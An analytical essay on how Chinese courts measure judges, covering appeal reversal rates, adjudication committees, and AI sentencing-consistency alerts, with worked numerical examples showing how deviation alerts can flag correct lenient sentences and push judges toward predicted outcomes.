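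The final results in this example are no worse than before, since the appeal court would have had the last word anyway. In a real court they could be worse, because judges who advise on a pending case depend on a colleague's summary and haven't heard the parties, and they may be reluctant to contradict their own advice on appeal.

Xin He found an example of how this can go wrong in the 2009 internal minutes of a basic court in a poor part of Shaanxi province. In 2000, a colleague had paid a woman 10,000 yuan for her right to buy an apartment through their employer. Housing prices tripled, and she sued to cancel the sale. She worked part-time for the court as a lay assessor (a citizen who sits with the judges), and every senior judge who discussed the case supported her except the president, who had ties to the defendant. The president suggested asking the intermediate court, where he had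 once headed the criminal division. The intermediate court considered the sale valid, and when the judges discussed the case again, all the others switched to the president's side. Xin He thought that the president had sensible arguments and that the law at the time allowed either outcome. But if the woman had appealed, her case would have gone to the intermediate court, which had already given its view.

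This court asked for written instructions in only 7 of the 1,401 civil cases it handled that year. Telephone calls between judges leave no such record, so the true number of consultations was probably higher.

### When the appeal judges know the trial court

Appeal judges can also be less independent because they know the people whose work they review. *Learning or Networking?* (Lin and Chang, 2025) studied judges in Taiwan who receive temporary promotions to a higher court, using a dataset of nearly a million cases, including 2,591 appeals. Appeal judges who were former colleagues of the trial judge were significantly less likely to reverse. Reversal rates were also lower overall after the temporary promotions. This would fit with judges learning to write better judgments, or at least judgments that the higher court likes, but the comparison does not establish what caused the fall.

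Zhu (2024), in *The Fall of the Patron Saint of Justice*, looked for a similar effect in mainland China. Chinese courts often move a promising appeal judge down to a trial court for a few years before a promotion. The judge usually becomes one of the trial court's leaders and needs a good record there, including a low reversal rate. The judge's former colleagues in the appeal court review the trial court's decisions, and may hope that a rising leader will remember a favor. Zhu used published judgments from 2014 to 2020 to compare trial courts that had received such a judge with those that had no moves in either direction.

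After the move, the share of appealed judgments that the higher court changed or sent back fell by about 2 percentage points, and it stayed about that much lower for the next three years. The abstract gives 8.4 points, which is roughly the total of those four yearly estimates. The fall was just as clear when Zhu left out the moved judge's own cases, so the higher court also changed or sent back fewer of the new colleagues' judgments. The share did not fall when a judge moved up, or when a legal assistant, who had little prospect of becoming anyone's boss, moved down.

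Zhu found no sign that reversals fell because the newcomer had trained the trial court to judge better. The number of appeals did not drop, and the trial court did not give longer reasons in its judgments. But when the appeal court upheld a decision, it cited more articles of law and gave shorter reasons, although the shortening was statistically significant in only one year. Zhu concludes that the appeal judges were lowering their standards for a friend.

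These are crude measures of quality, and they don't rule out conformity, in which judges move their decisions toward what the scorer expects, whatever the merits of the case. A judge who has just come from the appeal court knows what its members like. By passing this on, the judge could help a whole trial court write judgments that the appeal court would uphold, without making them any longer or more correct. Part of the later fall in reversals may also be a return to normal, because in the version without the moved judge's own cases, reversals were unusually high in the year just before the move.

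Neither study measured how often appeal judges gave advice in advance. Together, though, they give reason to doubt that appeal judges are neutral evaluators, and a trial court's reversal rate depends partly on who those judges are.

### Letting the committee decide

A judge can also pass a difficult case to the court's adjudication committee, the highest decision-making body in a Chinese court. The Shaanxi court's committee had eleven members, including the president, the vice presidents, the heads of the main divisions and the disciplinary inspector. Only four still tried cases regularly. The judge in charge of a case would present it, suggest an outcome, answer questions and leave the room. The committee then decided without hearing the parties. The published judgment stated that the committee had made the decision, but did not name its members or give their reasons.

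Xin He found that the committee discussed 430 cases in 46 meetings, which left about 20 minutes for each. Most were routine criminal cases that the court's rules sent there automatically, and the committee changed the suggested outcome in about 41 percent of those. Only 48 civil cases reached the committee, usually because a judge found the case hard to resolve and asked for help.

| What the committee did with the 48 civil cases | Cases | Share |
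|---|---|---|
| Accepted the judge's suggestion | 28 | 58.3% |
| Changed it | 4 | 8.3% |
| Asked a higher court for instructions | 7 | 14.6% |
| Something else | 9 | 18.8% |

The judges were not getting better answers from the committee, and most probably did not expect any. In one divorce case, a wife had applied for the second time, when courts customarily granted a divorce, but her husband had threatened to kill her and their child. The judge suggested refusing again, and the committee agreed. If the judge had granted the divorce alone and the husband had carried out his threat, the judge would have taken the blame. One judge explained that a judge who decides alone is fully liable, while each member of a panel of three carries a third of the liability. The committee spread the blame even more thinly, because it did not record votes, its members did not sign the minutes, and since the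 1990s nobody had punished a member for anything said there.

In practice, the president often made the decision. In 135 of the 148 criminal cases where the committee changed the suggested outcome, it largely followed the president. Other members' careers depended on the president, and some would change their position when they heard the president's. Xin He calls the committee a "black hole of responsibility" because nobody outside the room could tell who had decided the case.

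Passing a case to the committee doesn't necessarily prevent a reversal. Xin He cites two Chinese studies in which committee decisions often had higher appeal or remand rates than decisions judges made themselves. The committees may have received harder cases, but the finding suggests that judges went to them mainly for protection, since a reversal would then be the committee's mistake. A judge's individual score doesn't show whether the judge avoided reversals through good judgment or by sending risky cases to the committee, because those cases no longer count fully against the judge.

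The committee's defenders include the legal theorist Zhu Suli, who argues that it gives less experienced judges the benefit of their seniors' knowledge, keeps a court's decisions consistent, and lets judges resist outside pressure together. The Shaanxi minutes offer little support for this. They contain no case in which the committee tried to resist such pressure, and judges said that in two decades it had not issued any guidance on how to decide cases.

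The minutes cover a single court in one year. Other courts sent far fewer cases to their committees, and several basic courts in Shandong sent only 1.26 percent of their cases between 1999 and 2003. The committee dates from the 1930s and was not created by scoring. Judges also used it to protect themselves from violent litigants, complaints and suspicions of bribery, and the minutes can't show how much of its appeal came from the fear of a bad statistic.

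### When the higher court has its own score

A low reversal rate is a sign of good judging only if the appeal court is usually right, and Court J's leaders doubted that it was. They told the divisions to examine every decision that the intermediate court had changed or sent back. Court J's own adjudication committee reviewed all 16 such decisions in the first quarter of 2012. It rated the trial judge's work "satisfactory" in 8 cases, "basically satisfactory" in 6 and "unsatisfactory" in 2.

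The middle category seems to have meant that the intermediate court had looked into the facts more thoroughly or understood the law better, but that the trial judge had done well enough for someone with too many cases. By Court J's own account, the intermediate court had improved on the trial judge's work in about half of the cases, and only two of the judges had done badly. Court J was hardly a neutral reviewer, since its leaders had to explain why it came last, and an outside reviewer might have put fewer cases in the top category. Still, the leaders admitted that 8 of the 16 had weaknesses, so they weren't simply defending their judges.

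Some of their complaints were about specific cases. In one, the intermediate court had ordered a retrial so that a bank could join as a plaintiff, which Court J considered unnecessary. In another, about a hit-and-run accident, it had sent the case back because the facts were unclear, without saying which facts. In its newsletter, Court J blamed the remand on the defendant's sister, who had been writing letters to everyone. Court J thought the intermediate court wanted to stay out of trouble. If so, the appeal judges were handing a risky decision to someone else, as the Shaanxi judges did when they went to their committee. The trial court then had to deal with the case again, and the remand counted against its score.

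The CQAS also gave intermediate courts and the basic courts below them conflicting incentives. Some of its indices rose when a higher court reopened lower courts' final judgments and when it corrected them on retrial, but a basic court lost points for the same corrections.

These indices covered judgments already in force and did not directly reward an intermediate court for changing a decision on an ordinary appeal, so they can't explain the 16 reversals that Court J complained about. But they gave lower courts a reason to doubt that any correction was made in good faith, and strained a relationship that depended on lower courts accepting the higher court's judgment. The SPC ended the CQAS partly because lower courts had asked it to.

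Higher courts therefore had reasons to correct both too much and too little. An index might reward them for finding errors, while ties to a former colleague or advice already given might lead them to overlook some. These pressures apply to different cases, so they don't necessarily cancel out. The total number of corrections could look normal even if some parties lost good judgments and others were left with bad ones.

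### Fewer appeals and reversals in 2025

The SPC reported that appeals, reversals and remands all fell in 2025. Clearer and more accurate judgments would have this effect. The declines also mean that fewer people had to go through a second trial, which benefits them whether or not judging improved, provided they were content with the result.

The courts had also changed which cases could be appealed. As mediations and withdrawals rose that year, the share of civil cases that ended in other ways, mostly by judgment, fell from 59.9 to 52.6 percent, a drop of about 12 percent. If the mediated and withdrawn cases would otherwise have been appealed as often as the rest, the number of appeals per hundred cases would have fallen by about 12 percent, even if losing parties were as unhappy as before. The real effect was probably smaller, because many of the withdrawn cases may have been small claims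 that nobody would have appealed.

Court leaders lost the power to sign off on most judgments in 2015, but a reform that began in 2023 requires them to read many finished judgments before the court issues them. Under guidance the SPC published in early 2024, a leader who disagrees can't change the outcome directly, but can ask the judges to reconsider, or send the case to a meeting of specialist judges or to the adjudication committee. The court can't issue the judgment until the leader approves it, and Fan Chuanming regards this as a veto.

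Under the guidance, a court should also require leaders to read drafts in a type of case that was previously exempt if its rates of appeal or reversal are high. Fan Chuanming notes that these rates are a poor measure of whether the outcomes were right. A leader who reads a draft may catch a real mistake, or may ask for changes because the intermediate court tends to rule another way. Either would lower the reversal rate.

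Fan Chuanming also thinks that judges who weigh the consequences for themselves will usually stick to the established approach, which is safer, takes less time and produces better statistics. That may be good for the parties when the established approach is right. If it is wrong, nobody will reverse the judges who follow it, and the statistics will still improve as more judges follow it.

To find out which of these happened, the SPC would need to look at judgments that nobody appealed. It could draw a random sample, remove the names of the courts, and ask judges from another province, who had no score at stake and no former colleagues involved, how they would have decided each case.

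## What an AI consistency score measures

A consistency score measures how close a decision is to what an AI system predicts from similar past cases. If the gap is too wide, the system sends an automatic warning, called a deviation alert. The software can compare a draft judgment with thousands of earlier decisions before the court issues it, whereas the reversal rate depends on a losing party appealing. If judges from another province decided a sample of cases afresh, their answers would arrive long after the parties had their judgments.

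Chinese officials sum up the goal as "same case, same judgment". But people mean at least four different things by consistency, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another.

### Four meanings of consistency

Suppose two judges in one court hear the same number of ordinary theft cases, all alike in every way that matters. Judge A always gives six months in prison and Judge B always gives nine.

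Each judge is perfectly consistent over time, and a thief who comes before Judge A in January gets the same sentence as one who comes in June. But the judges aren't consistent with each other, so a thief's prison sentence differs by three months depending on which judge the court's computer picks.

Agreement with past decisions is harder to measure because it depends on which decisions are used for comparison. Judge A's six months match half of the court's record exactly and fall three months short of the other half. Agreement with a model's prediction is easy to calculate, but it is a different measure. A model trained on this record would probably predict the average, 7.5 months, which neither judge has ever given. Both judges would be 1.5 months off and get the same score.

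A consistency score does not measure whether a sentence is correct. If the correct sentence under the law is six months, Judge A is always right and Judge B is always wrong, yet their scores are equal. If both then switch to 7.5 months, each will be self-consistent and will agree with the other judge, the model and, before long, most past decisions, but every thief will get the wrong sentence.

Past sentences can also differ from what the legislature seems to have intended. In an earlier article, Bai Jianjun argued that the benchmark for a crime should be the average sentence judges actually give for it. *The Meaning of the Average Bare Sentence* (Bai Jianjun, 2010) examined more than 70,000 criminal sentences from 77 courts and found that the averages were well below the midpoint of the statutory range. A model trained on those sentences would therefore predict sentences more lenient than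 that midpoint. Data on past sentences can't show whether the judges or the legislators had the better idea of a normal punishment.

### From the case file to the alert

A deviation alert system extracts features from a case, finds similar cases, predicts an outcome, and warns the judge if the decision differs from the prediction by more than a set amount. The people who build and run the system make choices at every step, and those choices affect which judges get warnings.

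The software first turns the case file or draft judgment into a list of features. For a theft, these might be the value of the goods, any earlier convictions, a confession, and whether the thief repaid the victim. The list omits facts that nobody wrote down and facts that the software fails to recognize. For example, Chinese judgments describe a confession in several ways, and a program may not treat them all as the same thing.

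The system then looks for past cases with similar features. In *Supra-Normative Understanding and Practical Implications of Consistent Sentencing for Similar Cases*, Li Rong and Hu Ze'en (2025) point out that "similar" means something different at each stage of a judge's work. Two cases can be similar because they fall under the same offence, because the law applies to them in the same way, or because they call for the same sentence. Li and Hu argue that the third kind of similarity requires a stricter test than the other two. Two men who each stole a bicycle of the same value have committed the same offence, but a court may have good reason to punish one of them less.

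Consistency also depends on which courts' cases are searched. The SPC's 2020 guidance limits the search to its own cases and those of courts in the same province, as Jiang Guohua and Sun Qiwei (2024) explain in *The Regional Pattern of Judicial Justice*. They take this as a sign that the SPC accepts some regional differences. A sentence could therefore match every similar case in Jiangsu but differ from those in Sichuan.

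The prediction can be a simple average. *China*, the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's survey of AI in the country's criminal justice system, describes some sentencing software that works this way. In a drunk-driving case, a judge would select factors such as the driver's blood alcohol level, and the program would display the average sentence in similar past cases. Other programs work from official sentencing guidelines or use a neural network trained on past judgments.

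*Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making* describes a network trained on 460,486 published judgments to predict sentences. The researchers also devised a measure of how far an actual sentence strays from the expected one. By that measure, the offences most prone to deviation were dealing in obscene material for profit, harboring criminals, and misappropriating an organization's funds. Legal experts analyzed two of the cases the method had flagged, which is too few to show how often an unusual sentence is mistaken.

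The last two steps are simple arithmetic. According to the Oxford Institute, a platform at Jiangsu's high court compares the predicted sentence with the actual one, calculates a "deviance ratio", and issues a warning when the ratio passes a fixed threshold. If the ratio is the gap divided by the prediction, a nine-month sentence against a prediction of six gives

(9 − 6) / 6 = 50 percent

The threshold for warning a judge is a policy choice. Lowering it lets the system catch more bad sentences, but also makes it interrupt more judges who had good reasons.

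### One hundred thefts

An alert is useful if it picks out the wrong sentences. Suppose that a court has decided 100 theft cases and got every one of them right. In 80 cases the thief deserved six months. In the other 20 the thief deserved only three, because of a mitigating fact such as having stolen to pay for a sick child's medicine. The system records the value of the goods and the thief's earlier convictions, but it has no field for the motive. In its data the 100 cases are identical, so it predicts the same sentence for all of them:

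(80 × 6 + 20 × 3) / 100 = 540 / 100 = 5.4 months

The court sets a tolerance of one month. The table shows what happens to the 100 correct sentences and to a judge who overlooks the sick child.

| Sentence | Deserved | Given | Predicted | Gap | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ordinary thefts | 6 months | 6 months | 5.4 months | 0.6 | No |
| 20 thefts with the mitigating fact | 3 months | 3 months | 5.4 months | 2.4 | Yes |
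| A judge overlooks the mitigating fact | 3 months | 6 months | 5.4 months | 0.6 | No |

The system sends 20 alerts, all to judges who considered something the data left out. The judge who missed it gives the thief twice the deserved sentence and receives no warning. A judge who gave 5.4 months in all 100 cases would have a perfect score, although 80 thieves would get 0.6 months too little and 20 would get 2.4 months too much.

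The model would still look good on an ordinary accuracy test. Its average error over the 100 cases is

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.96 months

so its developers could truthfully report that its predictions are within a month of the real sentence on average.

Other prediction methods have the same problem. A program that predicts the most common sentence would predict six months for everyone, and so would one that follows guidelines that don't mention motive. The 20 lenient sentences would then be three months shorter than predicted, and the system would flag the same 20 judges.

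A wider tolerance removes false alarms but hides some real misconduct. Suppose a judge takes a bribe and gives three months to a thief who deserved six. The gap is 2.4 months, the same as for the thief with the sick child. A tolerance of one month flags both sentences and a tolerance of 2.5 months flags neither, so only someone who reads the case files can tell which one was corrupt.

Recording the motive would help more. The system would then predict three months for the 20 cases and six for the rest, so the false alarms would stop and the judge who overlooked the sick child would get a warning. But developers can't list every fact that might matter, and each new field divides the past cases into smaller groups. The system would predict the lenient sentences from 20 cases instead of 100, and a rarer fact might leave it with two or three.

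The court in this example makes no mistakes, so every alert is wrong. The same system would do better in a court that does make mistakes. Suppose that only 2 of the 100 thieves have the mitigating fact, and that judges give nine months to 10 of the others, who deserved six. The prediction rises to 6.24 months. The system flags the 10 harsh sentences and the 2 merciful ones, so 10 of the 12 alerts are correct. The value of the alerts depends on how often judges make serious mistakes and how often the missing facts matter. A court could find out how often each happens by having outsiders read a sample of flagged and unflagged files.

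### Correct decisions and coherent principles

Chinese scholars of criminal law have drawn the same distinction without using arithmetic. In *A Rational Examination of "Same Case, Same Judgment" in Criminal Cases*, Zhou Shaohua (2020) argues that no two cases are identical, so a difference in sentencing between two similar cases doesn't prove injustice. The difference is unreasonable if the punishments are no longer in proportion to the crimes, and justified if they are in proportion and fit each case better. By this test, the 20 lenient sentences are justified.

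In *The Practice of Sentencing and Its Future Direction*, Zhou Guangquan (2020) argues that the offender's culpability is the only standard for a correct sentence. Zhou says it matters little how precise prosecutors' sentencing recommendations are or how often judges adopt them. Wang Yijue (2025) makes a similar point about software in *The Substantive Path to Standardized Sentencing in the Age of AI*. Wang argues that an accurately predicted sentence is not necessarily just, and worries that a tool meant to assist judges could end up leading them.

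A decision can also be consistent with past cases without fitting the principles behind the law. Suppose the courts of one province have refused injury compensation to delivery riders for years because their contracts call them independent. A judge then awards compensation to a rider, reasoning that the law is meant to protect people who work under someone else's control, as these riders do. The judgment gets a poor consistency score because it departs from every similar case in the province. But it may be more coherent than the earlier judgments, because it treats riders like other workers in the same position.

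Fan Chuanming draws on the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin to distinguish consistency of policy from coherence of principle. Fan thinks Chinese courts promote consistency of policy through the way they manage judges. Court leaders control when a standard may change, and reviews and appraisals press judges to apply the current one. This helps the courts carry out government policy evenly. But it may harm coherence of principle, because policy changes with the times and a judge who follows it has less reason to work out what the law requires.

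The usual reasons for following an earlier decision are that people deserve equal treatment and may have relied on it. A judge who concludes that the decision was wrong may set those reasons aside. Fan Chuanming argues that China's similar-case rules are instead meant to control judges. A judge who departs from similar cases may have to refer the matter to court leaders, a meeting of specialist judges or the adjudication committee. The weight of an earlier case depends on the rank of the court that decided it.

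A division head told Fan Chuanming that the courts want this control because China has more than 200,000 judges and its regions differ greatly, so the same policy can have different effects in different places. The courts therefore had to take back some of the power they had given to frontline judges. Fan Chuanming's criticism is an argument about what judging should be, and doesn't measure how often judges have given up a better legal argument for the sake of uniformity.

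### What Chinese courts run

When the SPC stopped court leaders from signing off on most judgments, it worried that judges would rule differently in similar cases. *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?*, written for The Diplomat by the founders of China Justice Observer, explains that the SPC therefore required judges to search for similar cases before ruling. If a judgment conflicts with one from the same court or a higher court, the court's president and the head of the judge's division should step in.

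Some courts went further and built a system that automatically sends an "abnormal judgment warning" to the judge's superiors. When the two founders wrote, courts used it mainly to check criminal sentences. Fan Chuanming describes a similar system in one court, and reform documents from 2018 and 2019 call for automatic warnings when trials or their results deviate from the norm. Luo quotes one provincial high court as saying it was moving "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

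Judges who used the early search tools complained to the two founders that the suggested cases weren't similar enough to be very useful. Experienced judges saw no need for the tools, while newer judges were willing to learn from them. These were informal conversations from the late 2010s, and the matches have probably improved since then because software has become far better at reading text. Someone still has to decide what "similar" means, and Luo found that internal court authorities often do this, where one might expect the law to. Whoever chooses the features and the pool of past cases also influences which judges must explain themselves.

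Two other platforms, in the provinces of Jiangxi and Sichuan, check mainly what kind of case a judge has and whether the judge is following procedure. Papagianneas (2023) studied them in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, using reports that the courts wrote for an annual survey of court technology. The reports present the platforms as models for other courts, so they are good evidence of what the designers intended. But Papagianneas warns that they don't show how the platforms changed the behavior of judges or their leaders.

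The Jiangxi high court's platform screens each new case, flags sensitive ones to court leaders, and tracks those that have dragged on too long. It also monitors 41 "integrity risk" points in the judicial process and sends a warning if it detects a procedural error there. When an appeal court changes a judgment or sends the case back, the platform notifies the original judge, who can object online. The high court reported that the original judges were reluctant to object, and that appeal judges disliked it when they did.

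The intermediate court in Yibin, Sichuan, built a platform that uses checklists and a decision tree to find cases that need supervision. It looks for group disputes that could threaten social stability, difficult cases with a large public impact, cases that may conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one, and cases in which someone has accused the judge of misconduct. Only the third type concerns consistency. A court leader must respond to each flag, and the platform records any failure to do so. It can also alert the court above, or freeze a case after a procedural failure, such as a missed deadline, until a leader releases it.

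Checks like these enforce consistent procedure without assessing the outcome. *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts* (Papagianneas and Junius, 2023) found that official documents on court technology strongly emphasize applying the same rules and procedures in every case, whoever is involved. This protects litigants from judges who skip steps for a friend. But a judge could pass all 41 checkpoints in the Jiangxi system and still imprison an innocent person.

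Software also grades finished cases. Bao (2026), in *Bridging or Widening the Gap?*, a master's thesis at Lund University, examined a patent for one such system together with policy documents and reports from courts and prosecutors' offices. Courts had long checked quality by having colleagues assess samples of cases, relying on professional judgment and a shared sense of what was good enough. The patent's six-step method turns these practices into formulas. Bao argues that courts then discuss quality mainly in terms of the method's result categories, while legal reasoning and procedural fairness go unnoticed because they are hard to quantify.

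The CQAS had left out legal reasoning too. The thesis relies only on documents, and a patent does not show how widely courts use the method it describes. Bao's evidence is therefore stronger on what the designers chose to count than on how the results affect judges.

### Which warnings count toward a judge's evaluation

A warning is different from a score that affects a judge's pay or promotion. The table sets out what is known about each system.

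| System | What it checks | Known link to evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal judgment warnings (The Diplomat, Luo) | A judgment against similar past cases | Superiors get a warning and the judge must explain the departure; no scoring described |
| Jiangsu sentencing platform (Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice) | The actual sentence against the predicted one | Warning only |
| Yibin platform (Papagianneas) | The type of case and the procedure | Leaders and staff are accountable for neglecting sensitive cases |
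| Jiangxi platform (Papagianneas) | Sensitive cases, delays and 41 procedural points | Higher courts may use the data to evaluate judges and leaders |
| Similar-case guides in one city (Fan Chuanming) | A decision against official guides for that type of case | Courts use the guides as the standard for finding that a judge decided wrongly |

The clearest link is in the city Fan Chuanming describes, where a platform connects typical cases to a guide that sets out what a judge must establish in each type of dispute. The courts use the guide to judge whether a ruling was wrong, so agreement with an official reading of similar cases has become part of how they define a mistake. But the guide is a written document applied by people, which is different from scoring judges by how far their rulings are from a model's prediction.

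Papagianneas reports only that higher courts may use the Jiangxi platform's data for evaluation. Fan Chuanming's detailed survey of court management mentions no court that takes points off for a deviation alert.

Even without a formula, an alert could affect a judge's career, because the leaders who receive it also influence the judge's appraisal. In a separate article on digital courts, Fan Chuanming writes that technology lets supervisors follow a judge's work from start to finish and keeps a record of it, and that appraisals add to the pressure to standardize. The formal stakes vary. One court official told Fan that good and bad judges in that court differed in pay by about 1,000 yuan a year, which was effectively no incentive. Several officials said they often couldn't explain what the data they collected meant for a judge's work.

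### The case for checking judges against each other

Two people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances should not get different sentences because they had different judges. Chinese criminal law often sets wide sentencing ranges, so a harsh sentence and a lenient one can both be legal. A defendant sees only their own sentence and cannot know that another judge would have given half as much. An appeal court may not notice either, because it reviews one case at a time and finding the pattern requires comparing many cases.

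Wu Yuhao (2021), in *The Boundaries of Sentencing Discretion*, analyzed nearly 50,000 criminal judgments from Beijing for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. Differences between judges accounted for 5 to 11 percent of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective norm, a small number were far from it, and an even smaller group strayed from it in several types of crime. Wu recommends leaving the judges near the norm alone and concentrating on the outliers, particularly those who are outliers for several types of crime.

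Corruption strengthens the argument for monitoring courts with software. Before the reforms, court leaders could change the outcome of a case through an approval process that outsiders could not see, and Papagianneas links this to widespread corruption and unlawful interference. The rules now require leaders to record their interventions, but researchers found that many avoid doing so. A platform that logs every instruction automatically makes it riskier to influence a judge in private. It could also help an honest judge turn down a defendant's well-connected friend, because the judge can say that an unusually light sentence would trigger a warning. Software can also check every case, while leaders have time to read only some of them.

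These benefits would be worth some false alarms. How many depends partly on how differently courts sentence similar cases, and raw differences in sentences exaggerate this. Jiang and Sun split the gap between regions into a part that comes from differences in the cases and a part that comes from courts treating the same facts differently (a technique called Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition). Legal factors such as the seriousness of the crimes explained most of the gap, and judges' discretion had a limited effect, though courts in richer areas did treat the theft or loss of a given sum as less harmful. Jiang and Sun still suggest a model to track regional differences, along with software that adjusts the sums for local economic conditions.

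Wu's evidence about individual judges also supports a different kind of check from an alert on each draft. In the theft example, suppose that every judge hears 100 cases and that the court assigns them at random. Each judge will have about 20 thieves with a mitigating fact, so a judge who decides every case correctly will average about 5.4 months. A judge who adds an extra month to every sentence will average about 6.4. The chance variation in such an average is only

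1.2 / √100 = 0.12 months

where 1.2 is the standard deviation of the correct sentences. The harsh judge is therefore easy to spot, and the correct judges get no warnings for being merciful, because their merciful sentences are part of everyone's average. The court doesn't need to record the motive for this to work. It does need many cases and truly random assignment, and the method would not catch a judge who sold a single sentence.

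A court can also let judges compare sentences without sending anyone a warning. Cai Xilei (2023), in *Building Sentencing Information Systems*, describes databases in countries including Canada, Australia, Japan and Israel that let judges look up similar cases, read about the facts and see the range of sentences given. The judge then chooses the sentence that best fits the case. Cai writes that these systems have done much to make sentencing more even, and proposes that China add one to its existing guidelines. In the theft example, a judge who looked up similar cases would see that sentences cluster at three and six months, which the average of 5.4 months hides, and could read the files to find out why.

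China's courts also formally leave the final decision to the judge. On March 9, 2026, Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court (SPC), told the national legislature that courts must develop AI-assisted trial systems steadily and prudently. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), he added that the technology must remain assistive and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Under this principle, which the SPC adopted in December 2022, software cannot issue judgments and judges cannot blame a program for a bad sentence.

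It doesn't rule out deviation alerts, because the judge who wants to give the thief three months can still do so. But the judge would first have to explain the decision to a court leader. If a later review found the sentence too light, the judge alone would be responsible, and the file would show that the judge had ignored a warning.

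## Moving toward the predicted decision

A judge who wants to give the thief with the sick child three months can easily avoid the warning by choosing 4.4 months instead. The system predicts 5.4 months and allows a gap of one month, so a sentence of 4.4 months raises no alert and nobody asks for an explanation. A judge who chooses 4.4 months for this reason is conforming, because the judge moves the sentence toward the prediction while still believing that three months is right.

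Someone who sees only the sentence can't tell that this happened. The judge might have looked at the prediction and decided that three months was too lenient, drifted toward 5.4 because it was the first number on the screen, or been too busy to work out a sentence from scratch. In every case the sentence moves toward the prediction and the consistency score improves.

### Why a sentence moves

Courts hope that judges will learn from the system. A new judge who has been giving nine months for ordinary thefts may find out that colleagues give about six, and start giving shorter sentences because the colleagues have good reasons for theirs.

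Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, even if it has nothing to do with the question. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a well-known 2006 demonstration in which Birte Englich and colleagues had legal professionals toss two dice before choosing a sentence. The paper reports that even experienced professionals moved their sentences toward random numbers like these. Fear of a bad score can't explain that, because nobody was going to compare the sentences with the dice.

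A judge may also copy the suggested sentence to save effort. For a judge with forty files, copying takes a second, while working out a sentence may take an hour. A judge who copies for this reason has not formed an opinion for the system to change.

The theft example suggests how to tell these apart. If judges are conforming, the lenient sentences should cluster at 4.4 months, just inside the tolerance, as Spanish judges' output clustered just above the bonus threshold. Ordinary thieves should still get six months, since that sentence would not have triggered a warning. If the court widens the tolerance to two months, the cluster should move to 3.4 months.

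Anchoring would move every sentence toward the prediction, including those that would not have set off an alert. A judge who ends up 30 percent of the way toward the prediction would give ordinary thieves 5.82 months and the thief with the sick child 3.72, which still sets off an alert. The effect should weaken if judges write down a sentence before they see the prediction. Judges who follow the prediction to save effort should give many sentences of exactly 5.4 months, especially when caseloads are heavy, and spend less time on each file. A judge who has learned from the predictions should keep the new habit after the court switches the system off, and outsiders who read the files should agree with the new sentences more often than with the old ones.

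An experiment could more cleanly separate the effect of the number itself from conformity by varying what judges see and who else sees it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, varied which of two equally defensible scores a reviewer saw for an application, so any difference in decisions would have to come from the number itself. To test for conformity, a court would also need to vary whether the judge's superiors receive the alert. If judges depart from the prediction more often when only they can see it, worry about their superiors was influencing their decisions.

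### What Luo found in Chinese courts

No published study of Chinese courts seems to have run such a test. The closest evidence is Luo's fieldwork and document analysis, which describe three technologies that influence judges at different moments. The required search for similar cases shows judges other courts' outcomes early, when anchoring is most likely. Deviation alerts appear once there is a draft, and some platforms also propose a "correction" to it. Luo concludes that having to justify a departure to the court's leaders creates a presumption against independent reasoning.

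Some courts are experimenting with a third technology, software that drafts a whole judgment from templates, including the facts, the reasoning and the verdict. Judges in one Jiangsu court called their platform "multiple-choice justice" because it left them little room to add their own views before the judgment was final. Their remark is about drafting software, not alerts, and it could as easily describe judges saving effort as judges conforming, since a busy judge may be glad to pick from a list.

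Luo also reports that judges start from the outcome the system recommends and then look for precedents to justify it. If so, the written reasons are a poor guide to how the judge decided, even when they are well argued and cite the right cases.

Even without AI, Chinese judges' reasons don't always reveal what influenced them. China forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, but when Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) gave Chinese judges a realistic case to decide, earlier cases seemed to influence the outcome significantly. The judges typically read those cases before the statutes and spent more time on them, but rarely mentioned them in their reasons. An outsider who compared judgments from before and after the alerts could therefore miss a real change, or credit the software with an influence that similar cases already had.

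Luo's account is good evidence that some judges feel this pressure and can describe how it works. But Luo doesn't report how many judges changed a decision, in what share of cases, or by how many months, and has no comparison group of judges without the alerts. The SPC's leaders seem to share some of the concern. In the March 2026 speech that called for AI to stay in an assistive role, Zhang Jun also warned that relying on algorithms could compromise fairness, according to Caixin Global.

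### Shanghai's prosecutors and their judges

In China, prosecutors recommend a sentence and the judge decides whether to accept it. In Shanghai, both use a system called "206". It compares a case with past verdicts, using more than 50 variables, including the suspect's job and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect, and suggests a sentence. In *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026), Wu and Lin analyzed data from Shanghai's prosecution service and found that AI-assisted cases took 23 percent less time. Judges accepted 75.8 percent of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, compared with 65.6 percent of those made without it.

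The acceptance rate measures agreement between two officials who may both have seen the same prediction, so the difference of 10.2 percentage points doesn't show that the software helped prosecutors recommend better sentences. Wu and Lin's fieldwork suggests that the prediction influenced prosecutors, who said they found it very hard to depart from the system's number once they had seen it, even when the facts of the case might have called for doing so.

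In the example of the 100 thefts, the acceptance rate could rise without any improvement. Suppose the prosecutor copies the prediction and recommends 5.4 months for every thief, and the judge accepts any recommendation within a month of the sentence the judge has in mind. A judge who hasn't seen the prediction has six months in mind for 80 thieves and three for the other 20, and so accepts 80 recommendations. If seeing the prediction moves the judge from three months to 4.4 for those 20, the judge accepts all 100, although the recommendations are the same and 20 sentences are worse.

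Software that recorded each thief's motive would also bring the acceptance rate to 100 percent, by recommending three months for the 20 and six months for the rest. The acceptance rate is the same whether the software has made the sentences better or worse.

Lin and Li (2026), in *Bindingness or Determinacy*, argue that prosecutors influence judges' sentences by recommending an exact term, which acts as an anchor and leaves judges less room to decide. If the 206 system led prosecutors to ask for seven months instead of six to nine, judges might accept more recommendations simply because the terms were exact.

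Prosecutors may also have used the system more in simple cases, which are quicker to handle and easier to agree on, and that would explain part of both figures. Statistical adjustment may not fix the problem, and can make it worse. Benjamin Minhao Chen's *Big Data Cannot Answer All Questions About Chinese Courts* (2025) gives the example of comparing rich and poor litigants who all have lawyers. If the rich hire lawyers for any case and the poor only for doubtful ones, courts would look biased toward the rich even if they weren't.

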